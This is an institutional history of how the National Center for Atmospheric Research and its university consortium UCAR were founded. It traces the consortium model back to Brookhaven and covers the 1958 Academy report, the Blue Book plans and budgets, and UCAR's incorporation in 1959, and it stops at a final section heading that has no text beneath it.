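# The founding of the National Center for Atmospheric Research and its university consortium

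## Government money and university laboratories before 1956

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) is a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, whose about 800 employees study the weather, the climate and the sun's effects on the upper atmosphere. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, has been its main sponsor since it began in 1960. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit company that a group of universities incorporated in March 1959, runs NCAR and now has 129 member institutions. *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences* (Physics Today, 2026) called NCAR an oddity because it is neither a government laboratory nor a university.

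UCAR's founders adopted an existing arrangement, in which a group of universities ran a laboratory with government money. Nuclear physicists had worked it out on Long Island in 1946, when they wanted machines that no single university could afford. Radio astronomers were adopting it in 1956, the year a committee of the National Academy of Sciences began looking into the poor state of American meteorology.

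### What atmospheric research needed

Atmospheric research is the study of the air as a physical and chemical system. Forecasters use it, but researchers ask why the air moves and changes as it does. The sun heats the earth unevenly, and the differences in temperature set the air moving. The moving air carries heat and moisture elsewhere, which changes the pattern of heating that drives it. Water complicates this by absorbing heat when it evaporates and releasing it when it condenses into cloud. All of this happens on a spinning planet, at every scale from the winds circling the pole to a gust at a street corner. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research was the group of professors who planned the institute that became NCAR. In *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959), the committee conceded that nobody yet had a unified theory of air motion.

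The equations for a moving fluid were old by then, but nobody can solve them with pencil and paper for anything as irregular as the real atmosphere. A researcher can instead divide the air into a grid of points, take the wind, temperature and pressure at each one, calculate how those values will change over the next few minutes, and repeat the calculation from the new values many times. This requires a fast computer with a large memory. The University Committee wanted a machine of the most advanced commercial design, used only for basic research, and the mathematicians and programmers to run it.

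Calculations of this kind were limited by the available measurements, which had large gaps. Most weather observation served the daily forecast. Researchers poorly understood how heat moves in clouds, and they had only a very crude idea of how the air exchanges energy with the oceans, which cover most of the globe. Airplanes fitted with instruments could measure a storm on the spot, as the National Hurricane Research Project had shown, and radar could follow rain in three dimensions. Nobody had extended the flights to tornadoes or to the wind systems of the middle latitudes, because, according to the committee, researchers could not readily get the planes.

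The committee was arguing for funding, so its claims warrant some caution. It had consulted about 150 scientists, by its own estimate perhaps half of all Americans doing basic research on the atmosphere, and it reported near-unanimity. Yet the specialists who studied air motion with laboratory models said that their work did not need very large special facilities. The committee wanted several large facilities that scientists could share, but acknowledged that no single major one was required. That makes meteorology a less obvious candidate for a shared laboratory than nuclear physics, where much depended on one or two enormous machines.

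Much of the interest in meteorology came from military needs. According to NSF NCAR, as the center is now called, the campaigns of World War II had depended on the weather over vast regions. The armed services kept paying for university meteorology after the war. Participants at a planning meeting in January 1958 raised the fear that the military would come to dominate the field, according to Hallgren's *The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research and the National Center for Atmospheric Research* (1974).

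### The Academy, NSF and the National Science Board

This history involves three Washington bodies with confusingly similar names. The National Academy of Sciences is a private society, chartered by Congress in 1863, whose members elect new members and advise the government. It can appoint committees, publish reports and endorse plans, but it has no large research budget to distribute.

Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to fund basic science, which it ordinarily does by choosing among proposals from researchers. The founding law bars NSF from operating laboratories itself, so another organization must run any laboratory it funds. The National Science Board, an appointed body, sets NSF's policy and approves its large commitments, so a project that NSF's staff favors may still have to wait for the Board's approval.

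The Academy endorsed the plan for NCAR in July 1959. In September the Board authorized NSF to sign a contract worth up to $500,000, and NSF and UCAR signed one in June 1960, as Hallgren relates.

### How universities run a government laboratory

Suppose that several universities want a machine that none of them can afford. Under consortium management they go about it like this:

1. The universities form a nonprofit company and supply most of the trustees on its board.
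2. The company signs a contract with a federal agency to build and run a laboratory.
3. The agency pays the bills, and it usually owns the land, the buildings and the equipment.
4. The trustees hire a director, who hires the staff. These people work for the company and are not civil servants.

Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, is the model case. Nine private universities formed a company, Associated Universities, Inc., in 1946 to run it: Columbia, Cornell, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Pennsylvania, Princeton, Rochester and Yale. The company's *The Founding of the Brookhaven National Laboratory* gives the reasons for a cooperative laboratory. The wartime atomic program had left centers of nuclear research at Berkeley, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago, but none in the Northeast, where much of the country's scientific talent worked. The next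 experiments needed nuclear reactors and high-energy accelerators, which were extremely expensive, and trained people were scarce. The company's first president was Edward Reynolds, a vice-president of Harvard. The Harvard Crimson reported that Major General Leslie Groves, the head of the Army's atomic bomb project, had announced the appointment, a strong sign that the company would be working for the Army.

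The new company had almost no money of its own. For the first year, Columbia paid the salaries, office costs and travel out of its contracts with the War Department. On January 1, 1947, the latest of these became a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the atomic program. A letter contract dated January 7 allowed Associated Universities to assume all the expenses from the end of that month. The government also provided the land. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *General Lab Information*, the War Department transferred Camp Upton, a surplus army base, to the Commission rather than to the universities.

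When work formally began in 1947, *Time* estimated that the project would eventually cost about $50 million and have a permanent staff of 300 scientists. NSF's entire budget for 1951 was $225,000, according to the astronomer Kellermann's *The Beginning of NRAO* (2009).

With a company in between, no single university owned the accelerator that its rivals also used. If Columbia had owned it, physicists from Yale would have been guests, and Columbia would have decided how much time they got on the machine. The arrangement also benefited the government. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor, and that officials widely believed such restrictions made it hard to recruit scientists.

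### From physics to astronomy to meteorology

NSF first adopted the arrangement for radio astronomy, the study of radio waves from space. American astronomers wanted bigger antennas than their departments could build. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory was NSF's first big project, and Kellermann notes that NSF set up a separate funding line for large projects so that big telescopes and small grants did not have to come out of the same budget.

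Associated Universities offered to run the observatory. Merle Tuve, the physicist who chaired NSF's advisory panel on radio astronomy, disliked the growth of big science and of government spending on it, and opposed giving the company the job. The company submitted its proposal in August 1956, and after three months of bitter argument NSF gave it the contract. NSF had insisted on a site within 300 miles of Washington, which made Green Bank, West Virginia, an easy choice. Green Bank Observatory describes the result as the first national laboratory open to all scientists from around the world, a much broader arrangement than sharing a machine among nine founders.

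Other groups of universities set up companies of the same type. Physicists in the Midwest formed the Midwestern Universities Research Association to get a large accelerator in their region. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for years of design work, but the government never paid for the full-scale machine, so the association never got the laboratory its members wanted. The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy, founded in 1957, ran Kitt Peak National Observatory in Arizona for NSF. It still manages two of the astronomy centers on the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026).

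UCAR's organizers went to these companies for practical help. Their lawyer, Roy Wilkinson, visited Brookhaven in September 1959 to ask about tax exemption and personnel policies. The committee drafting UCAR's personnel policy used the Midwestern and astronomy associations as models. Its first report, in October 1959, covered general employee benefits and restrictions. Hallgren adds that the committee still had to set salary scales before a director could start hiring.

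In 1966 Physics Today judged that Associated Universities and similar groups had amply proved the wisdom of combining private university management with government funds. The magazine was reporting on 34 universities that hoped to run a new and much larger accelerator the same way. They included all nine founders of Associated Universities, whose willingness to do it again is probably better evidence that the arrangement worked than the magazine's praise.

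### Federally funded research and development centers

The government now calls laboratories of this kind federally funded research and development centers. Under section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the federal purchasing rules, a contractor runs such a center for a federal agency, to meet a long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors can meet as well. The contractor may be a university, a consortium of universities, another nonprofit or an industrial firm. The center gets access to government data, staff and property that an ordinary contractor would not have. In return, it must act objectively and independently, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

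NCAR was founded before the government adopted the term "federally funded research and development center" in November 1967. Until then, officials called such places Federal Contract Research Centers. The memorandum that changed the name also set criteria, which Gallo lists. A center had to get at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency, and the government had to own or pay for most of its facilities. The center also needed a relationship with its sponsor of about five years or more. Today an initial contract can run for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review.

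The United States had 41 federally funded research and development centers in February 2026. They spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Most have little in common with NCAR. The Departments of Energy and Defense sponsor 26 of them, including the nuclear weapons laboratories. NSF sponsors five, and university-founded companies run four of those.

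### Who decides what the laboratory studies

A contract can specify who pays and who hires, but it is much harder to specify who chooses the research. The universities want the scientists to choose it, while the agency has to defend the spending to Congress and can decline to renew the contract.

Brookhaven's later history illustrates how much power the sponsor holds when relations go bad. In January 1997 the laboratory reported radioactive tritium in the groundwater near one of its reactors. That April Associated Universities picked Peter Bond, a physicist at the laboratory, as interim director, but the Department of Energy, the successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, vetoed the choice. The trustees then proposed the company's president. The department agreed, but within days the energy secretary told the company that it had lost the contract. The fullest account is Bond's own (2018),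 in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of Brookhaven National Laboratory*. He attributes the veto to a senator's hostility to the company, though as the rejected candidate he is unlikely to be neutral. A new nonprofit took over in March 1998, and the laboratory could carry on under it because the government owned the site.

Influence over the research itself was usually less open. Associated Universities emphasized basic research from the beginning, the historian Allan Needell writes, but there was always an understanding, sometimes unspoken, that in return for federal support the leaders of the company and of Brookhaven would keep themselves informed about military needs. Lloyd Berkner headed the company from February 1951 and was one of the two chairmen of the committee on meteorology that the Academy organized in April 1956.

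## The 1958 Academy report

Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed its Committee on Meteorology early in 1956. Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the US Weather Bureau, had urged that somebody compare the research effort in meteorology with the size of the field's problems. Louis Rothschild, an under secretary at the Department of Commerce, which oversaw the Bureau, supported the idea. According to Physics Today, Bureau officials also feared that they would soon run short of trained people.

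Bronk chose eleven members. Berkner, of Associated Universities, shared the chair with Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist who worked in Stockholm. Three more members were meteorologists: Horace Byers of Chicago, Jule Charney of MIT and Thomas Malone of the Travelers Insurance Companies. The others were the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicists Edward Teller and Henry Booker, the oceanographer Carl Eckart, Hugh Dryden of the government's aeronautics committee and Paul Klopsteg, the associate director of NSF.

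Rossby and von Neumann died in 1957, which left nine members, only three of them meteorologists. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research later wrote that this mixture had given the Academy committee a desirable detachment. The Academy committee was detached about meteorology but less so about institutions, because Klopsteg was an officer of the agency it would name as the institute's sponsor, and Berkner's company already worked the way it would recommend.

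The full committee met six times in 1956 and 1957, at MIT, at the oceanographic institutions at Woods Hole in Massachusetts and Scripps in California, and at research centers in between. Members talked among themselves and with working scientists, on subjects from the aurora to the temperature of the deep Atlantic. They decided early that they could not consider research separately from the supply of trained people, and eventually set up a working group on each. The committee's secretary, John Sievers, visited most of the places that taught meteorology.

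The interim report is dated January 25, 1958. Libraries hold it as a 23-page National Research Council pamphlet titled *Research and education in meteorology* (1958). The University Committee reprinted the text in Appendix A of its 1959 plan, known as the Blue Book.

### Weather control

Bronk had asked for ways to increase "our understanding and control of the atmosphere". By 1958 experimenters had produced a little extra rain from clouds, cleared cloud from limited areas and slowed evaporation by spreading a very thin film over water, but each result held only under special conditions. The committee called a crash program to control large-scale weather unrealistic, and wrote that using the prospect of such control to argue for more money would be a violation of trust. Telling whether an experiment had changed the weather required a quite precise forecast of what would have happened without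 it.

The committee's main arguments were scientific and economic. It valued existing weather knowledge at more than $1 billion a year and cited an oil industry estimate that modestly better long-range temperature forecasts would be worth $100 million a year, but gave no calculation for either figure. It kept weather control as a supporting argument because success, however unlikely, would matter a great deal.

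### What was wrong with the research

University research in meteorology cost less than $3 million a year. The Defense Department was the main source of funds, which it provided through contracts, mostly for small projects. The committee thought the amount inadequate, and it gave as much attention to how the money was provided.

Support could stop at short notice. In the fall of 1957, ceilings on government spending ended many university contracts, which interrupted the work and, in the committee's view, discouraged good students from entering a field where programs might not last. Even the one major project at the time, the National Hurricane Research Project, was in serious jeopardy for several months after the 1957 season, and the committee could foresee only one more year for it.

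The contracts were also too small for some of the work. The committee accepted that much research would always be individual and might need only pencil and paper. But a team that wants to describe a hurricane or a line of thunderstorms needs radar, aircraft and a network of observing stations, all working at once. The committee wrote that dividing the money into many little projects had wasted much effort.

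The committee admitted that there would have been little basic research of any kind if military sponsors had not taken a generous view of which research might be useful to them. It expected them to become less generous as the Air Force concentrated on the weather problems of its existing weapons and tactics.

The committee also found that atmospheric research needed physicists, chemists and mathematicians as well as meteorologists, but the specialties were drifting apart, and people who studied the upper atmosphere worked separately from those who studied the weather below it. Researchers needed large, elaborate equipment. Their calculations were beginning to strain commercially available computers, and the committee expected satellites to make the research at least ten times more complex.

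### Too few meteorologists, and too few with doctorates

About 90% of working meteorologists worked for the government. The committee counted 2,464 civil servants, 2,327 people in the armed forces, 347 in industry and 135 in colleges and universities. The committee believed that most young scientists found government careers unattractive, and that this kept students away from meteorology.

The committee used an NSF survey from 1953–54 to compare meteorologists with other scientists:

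| Field | Doctorate (%) | No degree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologists | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| Geologists | 16.6 | 3.0 |
| Mathematicians | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| Chemists | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Physicists | 51.1 | 1.7 |
| Astronomers | 65.2 | 2.7 |

These figures make the situation look worse than it was, because employers used "meteorologist" loosely. The Weather Bureau promoted people without degrees based on their experience, and enlisted men in the Air Force and Navy made forecasts. The committee acknowledged this. The number of new doctorates is better evidence of a shortage in research. The country produced an average of ten a year between 1953 and 1957, according to Physics Today, which cites a 1988 article by the former NSF historian George Mazuzan.

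Meteorologists were in short supply because too few students were applying to study the subject. Low pay does not explain this, since meteorologists with doctorates had a median salary of $7,850, the same as physicists and more than any other group in the survey. The universities also had room. Seven offered a doctorate in meteorology, four more offered one in another science with meteorology as an option, and many departments could have taken 50 to 100% more students. But few schools or colleges taught the subject, and the committee thought that young people knew it mainly from television weathermen. A third of all meteorologists were in a single five-year age group, the veterans whom the armed services had trained during World War II, and the younger age groups were much smaller.

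Teaching also needed work. University staff told the committee that their courses should contain more mathematics, physics and chemistry and less routine forecasting. They all considered the textbooks deficient, and those who had written one said it sold too few copies to be worth the effort. NSF had awarded about 900 fellowships in six years, six of them to meteorologists. The committee suspected that students did not know about the fellowships, but it did not report how many had applied, so it is equally possible that meteorologists applied and were rejected.

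### The recommendations

The committee put the universities first, recommending an immediate increase of 50 to 100% in support for basic research in meteorology at universities and similar institutions. The money was to come mainly from federal agencies that already funded such research, with an assurance that it would continue.

The second recommendation was for a National Institute of Atmospheric Research. A corporation sponsored by a group of universities would run it under a contract with NSF, and any other agency that wanted to contribute would use the same contract. (UCAR's *The Blue Book that started it all* (2010) mistakenly says that NSF would operate the institute.) The institute was to have a large computer, a squadron of research aircraft and laboratories for studying the atmosphere with radio waves, light, rockets and satellites. The committee wanted it as close as possible to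 a university with strong graduate departments in mathematics and physical science, so that students would benefit.

The report estimated that the institute would need $50 million for buildings and equipment over five years, and about $15 million a year by the end of that period. The proposed increase for universities was less than $3 million a year, on a base of under $3 million. The institute would cost at least five times as much each year as all existing university research. The committee did not itemize either of its estimates for the institute. A year later, the University Committee itemized its own and reduced the capital cost to about $33 million.

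The other four recommendations would cost much less. The American Meteorological Society was to expand at least tenfold its efforts to interest students in meteorology, with federal money if necessary. University departments were to form a joint committee on courses, recruitment, fellowships and textbooks. A group of professors was to offer to help the Weather Bureau train its staff, and meteorologists were to learn what fellowships existed and steer good students toward them.

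### Did the findings call for an institute?

Much of what the committee found did not show a need for a new laboratory. The first recommendation included longer contracts, which could address the problem of contracts ending without warning. It also included university funding from a civilian agency, which could replace military sponsors who bent research toward their own needs. The shortage of students called for publicity, fellowships and better courses. If anything, the shortage counted against a new laboratory, which would have to hire from a field producing ten doctorates a year.

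The case for an institute rested mostly on equipment. No department could justify a squadron of aircraft for its own use, and the committee argued that a department that acquired one would end up shaping its research and teaching around it. This is a good argument for sharing aircraft but a weaker one for sharing computers, since a university can rent time on somebody else's. It also doesn't by itself justify a permanent scientific staff, because a small organization could own the planes and lend them to visiting professors.

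The committee had found that physics, chemistry and mathematics had far more people than meteorology, and it believed an institute could staff itself by attracting some of them with careers in atmospheric research. It may well have been right, but it gave no evidence that physicists who would not join a university department would join an institute. It also suggested attracting them with postdoctoral fellowships, which would cost much less, and praised MIT and Chicago for bringing the disciplines together without an institute. MIT had abolished its undergraduate degree in meteorology and combined graduate training with the other earth sciences, and Chicago had tied its work on clouds and atmospheric chemistry to its physics and chemistry departments. Still, these were two of the strongest departments in the country, and the committee offered them as models because the others had not done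 the same.

Of the report's findings, fragmentation is the hardest to count for or against an institute. A large grant to several universities could pay for a coordinated study of storms, and the hurricane project was already a joint effort of two government departments. But that project's troubles showed that a temporary arrangement could easily lose its funding and a team that had taken years to assemble, while an institute with a long contract would be harder to close.

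The evidence was strong for larger and steadier grants, fairly strong for shared equipment, and weaker for a large resident staff. The committee answered that grants alone would strengthen the existing departments without bringing in enough outsiders, and that the two measures had to be taken together.

### The New York conference and Iselin's dissent

On January 31, 1958, six days after the date on the report, Malone chaired a conference in New York to discuss it. Hallgren lists 21 people present, including several members of the Academy committee, the heads of university meteorology departments, Reichelderfer, and Leland Haworth of Brookhaven.

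The conference endorsed the report. Its resolution called for substantially more support for basic research and for an institute run by an association of universities, and it asked the Academy to start organizing the institute with the universities at once. Twelve people signed, including Byers, who was endorsing his own committee's work. Most of the signers represented universities that stood to gain bigger grants and a share in running the institute, so their approval is not very strong evidence for the plan. However, they recognized that their universities might at first lose some staff to the institute.

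The fear of military domination raised at the meeting had a solid basis. By the committee's count, 44% of meteorologists and 306 of the 711 students were in the military, and the Defense Department was paying for most of the universities' research. Sending all the institute's money through NSF would at least put a civilian agency between the scientists and the armed services.

The only recorded opposition came from Columbus Iselin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who stated that it was unwise to push ahead with such an institute at that time. Hallgren does not give Iselin's reasons, and does not list him among those present, so the statement may have been written. Another oceanographer, Roger Revelle of Scripps, signed the resolution. But Byers worried that the Academy's separate committee on oceanography would be hostile, and named Iselin among those with concerns.

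By late March, Iselin had agreed with Henry Houghton, the MIT meteorologist who led the universities' planning, that physical oceanographers worked on similar problems. He had also offered to raise the plan with the oceanography committee. Houghton attended the committee's meeting on April 26 and found general support for the institute, but the oceanographers did not name anyone to join the planning.

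The Academy committee formally presented its report on February 5, 1958, to Bronk and to the president's science adviser, the director of NSF, and officials from the Commerce and Defense Departments. Bronk released it to the public with a statement urging the government to consider it seriously. He wrote that university direction would ensure that the institute could meet the needs of government agencies and "defense establishments" as well as help university departments.

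## Planning the institute and forming the corporation, 1958 to 1959

On February 14, 1958, Henry Houghton of MIT wrote to the heads of the active university meteorology departments, calling them to a meeting in Los Angeles. The Academy committee had recommended an institute run by a group of universities, but no such group existed yet. Thirteen months later, the universities had formed one, with a name, a charter and a detailed plan for a laboratory of 550 people, but it still had no site, no director and no commitment from NSF to pay for the laboratory.

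### The University Committee

The department heads met at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from February 26 to 28. They formed the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, with Houghton as chair. They wanted a member from each department that awarded doctorates in meteorology, and at least one from a department that studied the physics of the upper atmosphere. By June, fourteen universities were represented. The Academy paid the members' travel costs until NSF approved a grant of $52,400 that month.

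Houghton appointed three working groups. Dale Leipper of Texas A&M led the one on university research, which surveyed the departments. The 17 universities that did most of the research were receiving about $3.5 million a year in research contracts and grants, and estimated they would need $7.4 million within three to five years.

Seymour Hess of Florida State led the manpower group. It first wanted many more NSF fellowships. By March it had learned that NSF could not reserve fellowships for one field and that the universities lacked qualified students for the assistantships they already had, so the committee turned to other methods. The American Meteorological Society agreed to send research meteorologists on lecture tours of colleges, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for ten fellowships of $4,000 each for graduates in subjects such as physics and mathematics.

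Reid Bryson of Wisconsin led the third group, which dealt with the proposed institute. At the UCLA meeting, the group had already written down much of the case that the committee would make over the next year.

The members had agreed to reach their conclusions independently of the Academy committee. In June they called it striking that the two bodies agreed almost exactly, since only Horace Byers of Chicago belonged to both. The agreement was less striking than they suggested, because eight of the 14 members had already endorsed the institute by signing the New York resolution in January, before their own committee existed, and the Academy committee had sent a representative to every meeting.

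### A facilities laboratory or a "think tank"

The committee met again in Madison, Wisconsin, on March 28 and 29, and discussed what kind of place the institute should be. It could be a facilities laboratory, which would run aircraft, radar and computers for scientists who needed them, or a "think tank" like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where eminent scholars work on theory without having to teach. Members also asked whether one institute could be both, but Hallgren records no decision.

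The choice would affect whom the institute hired. A facilities laboratory mostly needs engineers, technicians and flight crews, whom meteorology departments seldom employed in large numbers, while a think tank needs first-rate theorists, whom every department wanted.

The clearest answer is in the building supplement to the Blue Book of February 1959. The planners had found both views among the scientists they consulted. They thought the institute should accommodate both, and they expected the balance to change repeatedly. Their architects put the shops and a large work yard out of earshot of the quiet offices, with a library and a common room at the center. The plans also included small rooms for vigorous discussion, each with a blackboard and a coffee pot but generally no telephone. The planners did not settle which kind of work should come first when there was not enough money for both,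 and people at NCAR later quarreled over that.

### The First Progress Report

The committee issued its First Progress Report in June 1958. It gave four reasons for an institute:

1. The fundamental problems of the atmosphere are global and important, and research on them should be on a matching scale.
2. Research on that scale needs facilities and technical help beyond what a single university can properly provide.
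3. The problems are hard enough to need the best people from several disciplines, working together in a way that is not feasible in one department.
4. An institute could keep research and education together without unbalancing the universities.

The fourth reason came from the committee's belief that a university which took on one of these problems alone would end up with a project so large that its teaching would suffer. A separate institute would keep the project off campus, while professors and graduate students could still go there to work. This would keep research and education together only if people moved between the institute and the universities, so the committee wanted most of the scientists to be "transient or only quasi-permanent", typically coming for a year or two on leave from another institution.

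The committee soon modified that principle. When members discussed a draft with Paul Klopsteg of NSF in May, someone suggested saying explicitly that the institute would need some permanent staff. By February 1959 the committee was proposing that half the scientists be permanent, to give the research direction and continuity.

The other operating principles changed less. A corporation of universities would control the institute, but scientists from other universities, other organizations and other countries could use it on equal terms. The staff would do basic research, chiefly on problems too large for a single university department, and would make a major effort to develop better measuring instruments. The institute had to attract physicists and chemists as much as meteorologists, and its work had to strengthen the university programs.

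Most of the money would have to come from the federal government, through NSF. In May the members had generally thought it undesirable to get all government support from one agency. Their immediate worry was that the other agencies would treat the institute as a reason to stop paying for research at universities. In July Houghton wrote to the Defense and Commerce Departments on behalf of the 14 universities. The universities would hesitate to sponsor a national center if that fear had a real basis. Paul Foote replied for Defense that it would keep up a broad program of basic research in areas that contributed to its mission. Sinclair Weeks, the secretary of commerce, agreed that basic research at the universities must continue. Neither promised an amount.

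The committee asked that support for the universities increase immediately by $1.5 million to $2 million a year and double within three to five years, and that their contracts run for at least three years. It estimated that the institute would cost $57 million over its first six fiscal years.

### Seventeen conferences

The committee now needed a scientific program. Malone, who had chaired the New York conference, agreed to serve as temporary executive director. By early September he had recruited Roscoe Braham of Chicago, William von Arx of Woods Hole and, part time, Jule Charney of MIT.

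Between September and December they held 17 two-day conferences, each on a single subject such as ozone, severe storms or cloud physics. They asked participants to review what scientists knew about the subject, suggest what the institute could do and what equipment it would need, and give their opinion of the institute's advantages and disadvantages.

Hallgren says about six people usually attended each conference, but the University Committee's list of participants averages ten, ranging from four for tropical meteorology to 15 for statistical methods. The list has 170 entries. Some two dozen people went to more than one conference, so it represents about 145 individuals, not counting Malone's other staff. That is slightly fewer than the committee claimed, but an unusually wide consultation for such a small field.

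The staff turned their notes into what they called a "straw" institute, a sample plan for estimating costs. The scientists the institute later hired would be free to change it. Because the discussions were informal, the staff published no proceedings, but they sent a draft to the 17 conference chairmen for comment. Three of those chairmen sat on the University Committee and a fourth was Charney, so their review was only partly independent.

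Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, chaired the conference on atmospheric chemistry, where most participants thought the institute would be more effective as part of a single university. Their argument had merit, because a university already has the physicists, chemists and mathematicians whom the committee hoped to attract. But the host university would have had an advantage over the others, which consortium management was meant to prevent. The committee still planned an institute physically and administratively independent of any one university, though preferably close to a good one.

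The conferences influenced the contents of the plan much more than the case for having an institute. The four reasons the committee gave NSF in February 1959 were almost word for word the ones it had published the previous June.

### What the Blue Book proposed

Malone had hoped to have a report ready for the National Science Board's meeting on January 23, 1959, but three university administrators whom the committee had asked to review it wanted more time. They went through the report and the budget with the staff on January 30 and approved both. Houghton sent the report to NSF director Alan Waterman on February 17.

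The Blue Book divides the research into four areas:

- Atmospheric motion covers winds of every size, from the global circulation down to small eddies.
- Energy exchange covers the ways in which air gains and loses heat, through sunlight, infrared radiation, evaporation and contact with land and sea.
- Water substance covers the formation of clouds, rain and snow.
- Physical phenomena covers electricity, chemistry, light and sound in the air, and much of the upper atmosphere. One of its open questions was whether burning fuel was increasing the carbon dioxide in the air.

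The committee proposed physical, mathematical and chemical laboratories that would each work on all four areas and share the same equipment, rather than a separate department for each area. A scientific director would run the institute, under trustees from the member universities.

The equipment was to include nine airplanes: two light and two heavier twin-engine planes, three four-engine DC-6s, and two B-57 jet bombers on loan from the Air Force. The institute would rent a large computer for about $1.1 million a year and employ 44 people to run it. Radar and other instruments for probing the air with radio waves and light would cost about $6 million. A library of 300,000 volumes would take eight years to assemble. The librarian who planned it said such a job normally took three or four generations. The main building would cost $14.7 million.

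By 1965 the institute was to have 108 scientists, 206 technical and professional staff and 236 support staff. About half the scientists would come from the atmospheric sciences, and about half of those would be visitors, so the institute would need 25 to 30 permanent atmospheric scientists. Even at the existing rate, universities would award about 60 doctorates in meteorology over the six years to 1965, which the committee considered sufficient. The institute could probably have filled its posts from these graduates, but the universities hoped to double their own research and would want the same people.

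The committee expected the staff and the spending to grow as follows:

| Fiscal year | Scientists | All staff | Operating costs ($ million) | Capital costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8 | 21 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| 1961 | 25 | 75 | 2.35 | 14.24 |
| 1962 | 45 | 155 | 3.41 | 7.42 |
| 1963 | 65 | 255 | 6.38 | 7.93 |
| 1964 | 85 | 435 | 11.47 | 2.65 |
| 1965 | 108 | 550 | 13.30 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 38.04 | 33.25 |

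Hallgren summarizes this budget as $50 million for the first five years and $13 million a year after that. The second figure matches the operating costs for 1965, but the first is too low, since the table adds up to $57 million for the first five years and $71.3 million for all six. The six-year estimate had risen by a quarter since June. Aircraft were the largest operating expense. Flying them in 1965 would cost $4.36 million, slightly more than the wages of all 550 employees.

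### An example: how clouds make rain

A cloud consists of water droplets that have condensed around specks of salt or dust. Most droplets are too small to fall as rain, but some grow large enough, and in 1958 scientists did not fully understand how.

Studying how rain forms required several kinds of measurement in the same cloud. Researchers had to fly through it and record the number and type of particles, the size of the droplets, the amount of liquid water, the temperature and the electric field. They needed readings a few feet apart, whereas a reading every few miles is enough for studying a large weather system. Meanwhile, radar on the ground and in the air had to track the rain as it formed. The existing instruments were unreliable and the radars poorly suited, so engineers first had to build better ones.

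Researchers also have work to do on the ground. Experimenters need a cold chamber and a vertical wind tunnel, where rising air can hold a drop in place while they watch it. Chemists can use water's isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of its atoms, to trace where it has been. Theorists who calculate how droplets grow need as powerful a computer as anyone else in the field.

The University Committee thought twin-engine planes could do most of the flying. The four in its plan would cost $1.82 million to buy and equip and $845,000 a year to operate. The 17 main universities each had an average of about $206,000 a year for all their atmospheric research, so an average department would have needed about four times that income to operate the four planes. The full fleet of nine would cost more each year than all 17 universities together received for atmospheric research.

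A department could have started with one light plane, which would cost only about $130,000 a year to operate. The committee acknowledged that universities could in theory afford small planes and said they lacked them because their funding was unstable, which is a reason for longer grants more than for an institute.

It argued more convincingly for keeping the whole operation together. Instruments for studying clouds were often too complex to move from one plane to another, and earlier projects had built very good flying laboratories and then broken them up. To do all of this, a university department would need a plane, instrument makers, radar engineers, chemists and programmers, and would have to keep them for years for just one of the many subjects it taught.

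### From committee to corporation

The University Committee could not legally sign a contract with NSF. Even its own grant had gone to MIT on its behalf. In May 1958 it resolved to set up a corporation, and on June 3 it wrote to the presidents of the 14 universities. All of them agreed to send representatives to a meeting, though with varying enthusiasm. Raymond Allen, the chancellor of UCLA, was strongly in favor, while P. Stewart Macaulay, the provost of Johns Hopkins, had definite reservations. Macaulay was later one of the three reviewers who held up the Blue Book.

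The representatives met at Pennsylvania State University on July 18 and 19. They unanimously endorsed a nonprofit corporation and drafted an agreement that would take effect once seven universities had signed it. The corporation would run the institute, foster research at the individual universities, and train people for the field. Each university would pay a fee of $2,500 and might later have to pay up to $2,000 a year for five years. Each was therefore risking at most $12,500 for a share in running a laboratory that would cost tens of millions of dollars. Because they risked so little, their unanimity is only modest evidence that they thought the institute was a good use of public money.

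Chicago, Wisconsin and Texas A&M had approved the agreement by the end of July, and the required seven universities had approved it by mid-September. Florida State and Washington found that they could not legally join such a corporation at the time, though both continued to support the plan. The other 12 announced their decision on October 9 at a New York Board of Trade dinner attended by more than a thousand business leaders. Lawrence Kimpton, the chancellor of Chicago, welcomed the institute in a statement but said it should add to the research in university laboratories, not replace it.

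On December 5, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, the representatives adopted the company's bylaws and named it the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, which gave it the same initials as the committee. Houghton then hired a Boston lawyer, John Woolsey, who advised incorporating in Delaware. The procedure there was simple and cheap, and the institute did not yet have a site that might have favored incorporating in another state. Individuals had to act as incorporators because most of the universities faced legal restrictions on doing so.

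Houghton and three colleagues, who acted by proxy, incorporated UCAR in Dover, Delaware, on March 16, 1959. The incorporators met on March 19 to elect the original members. Florida State's legal problem turned out to prevent it only from being an incorporator, so they elected it along with the 12 universities that had signed the agreement. The 13 original members were:

- Arizona
- California
- Chicago
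- Cornell
- Florida State
- Johns Hopkins
- MIT
- Michigan
- New York University
- Pennsylvania State
- Saint Louis
- Texas A&M
- Wisconsin

The corporation had 13 member universities when its trustees first met, on April 2, 1959, in Tucson. Washington became the fourteenth in April 1960. UCAR has since described the Tucson meeting as the first meeting of its 14 member universities, an understandable mistake because the same 14 universities had served on the University Committee and eventually belonged to the corporation.

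## Winning over NSF and finding a director, 1959 to 1960

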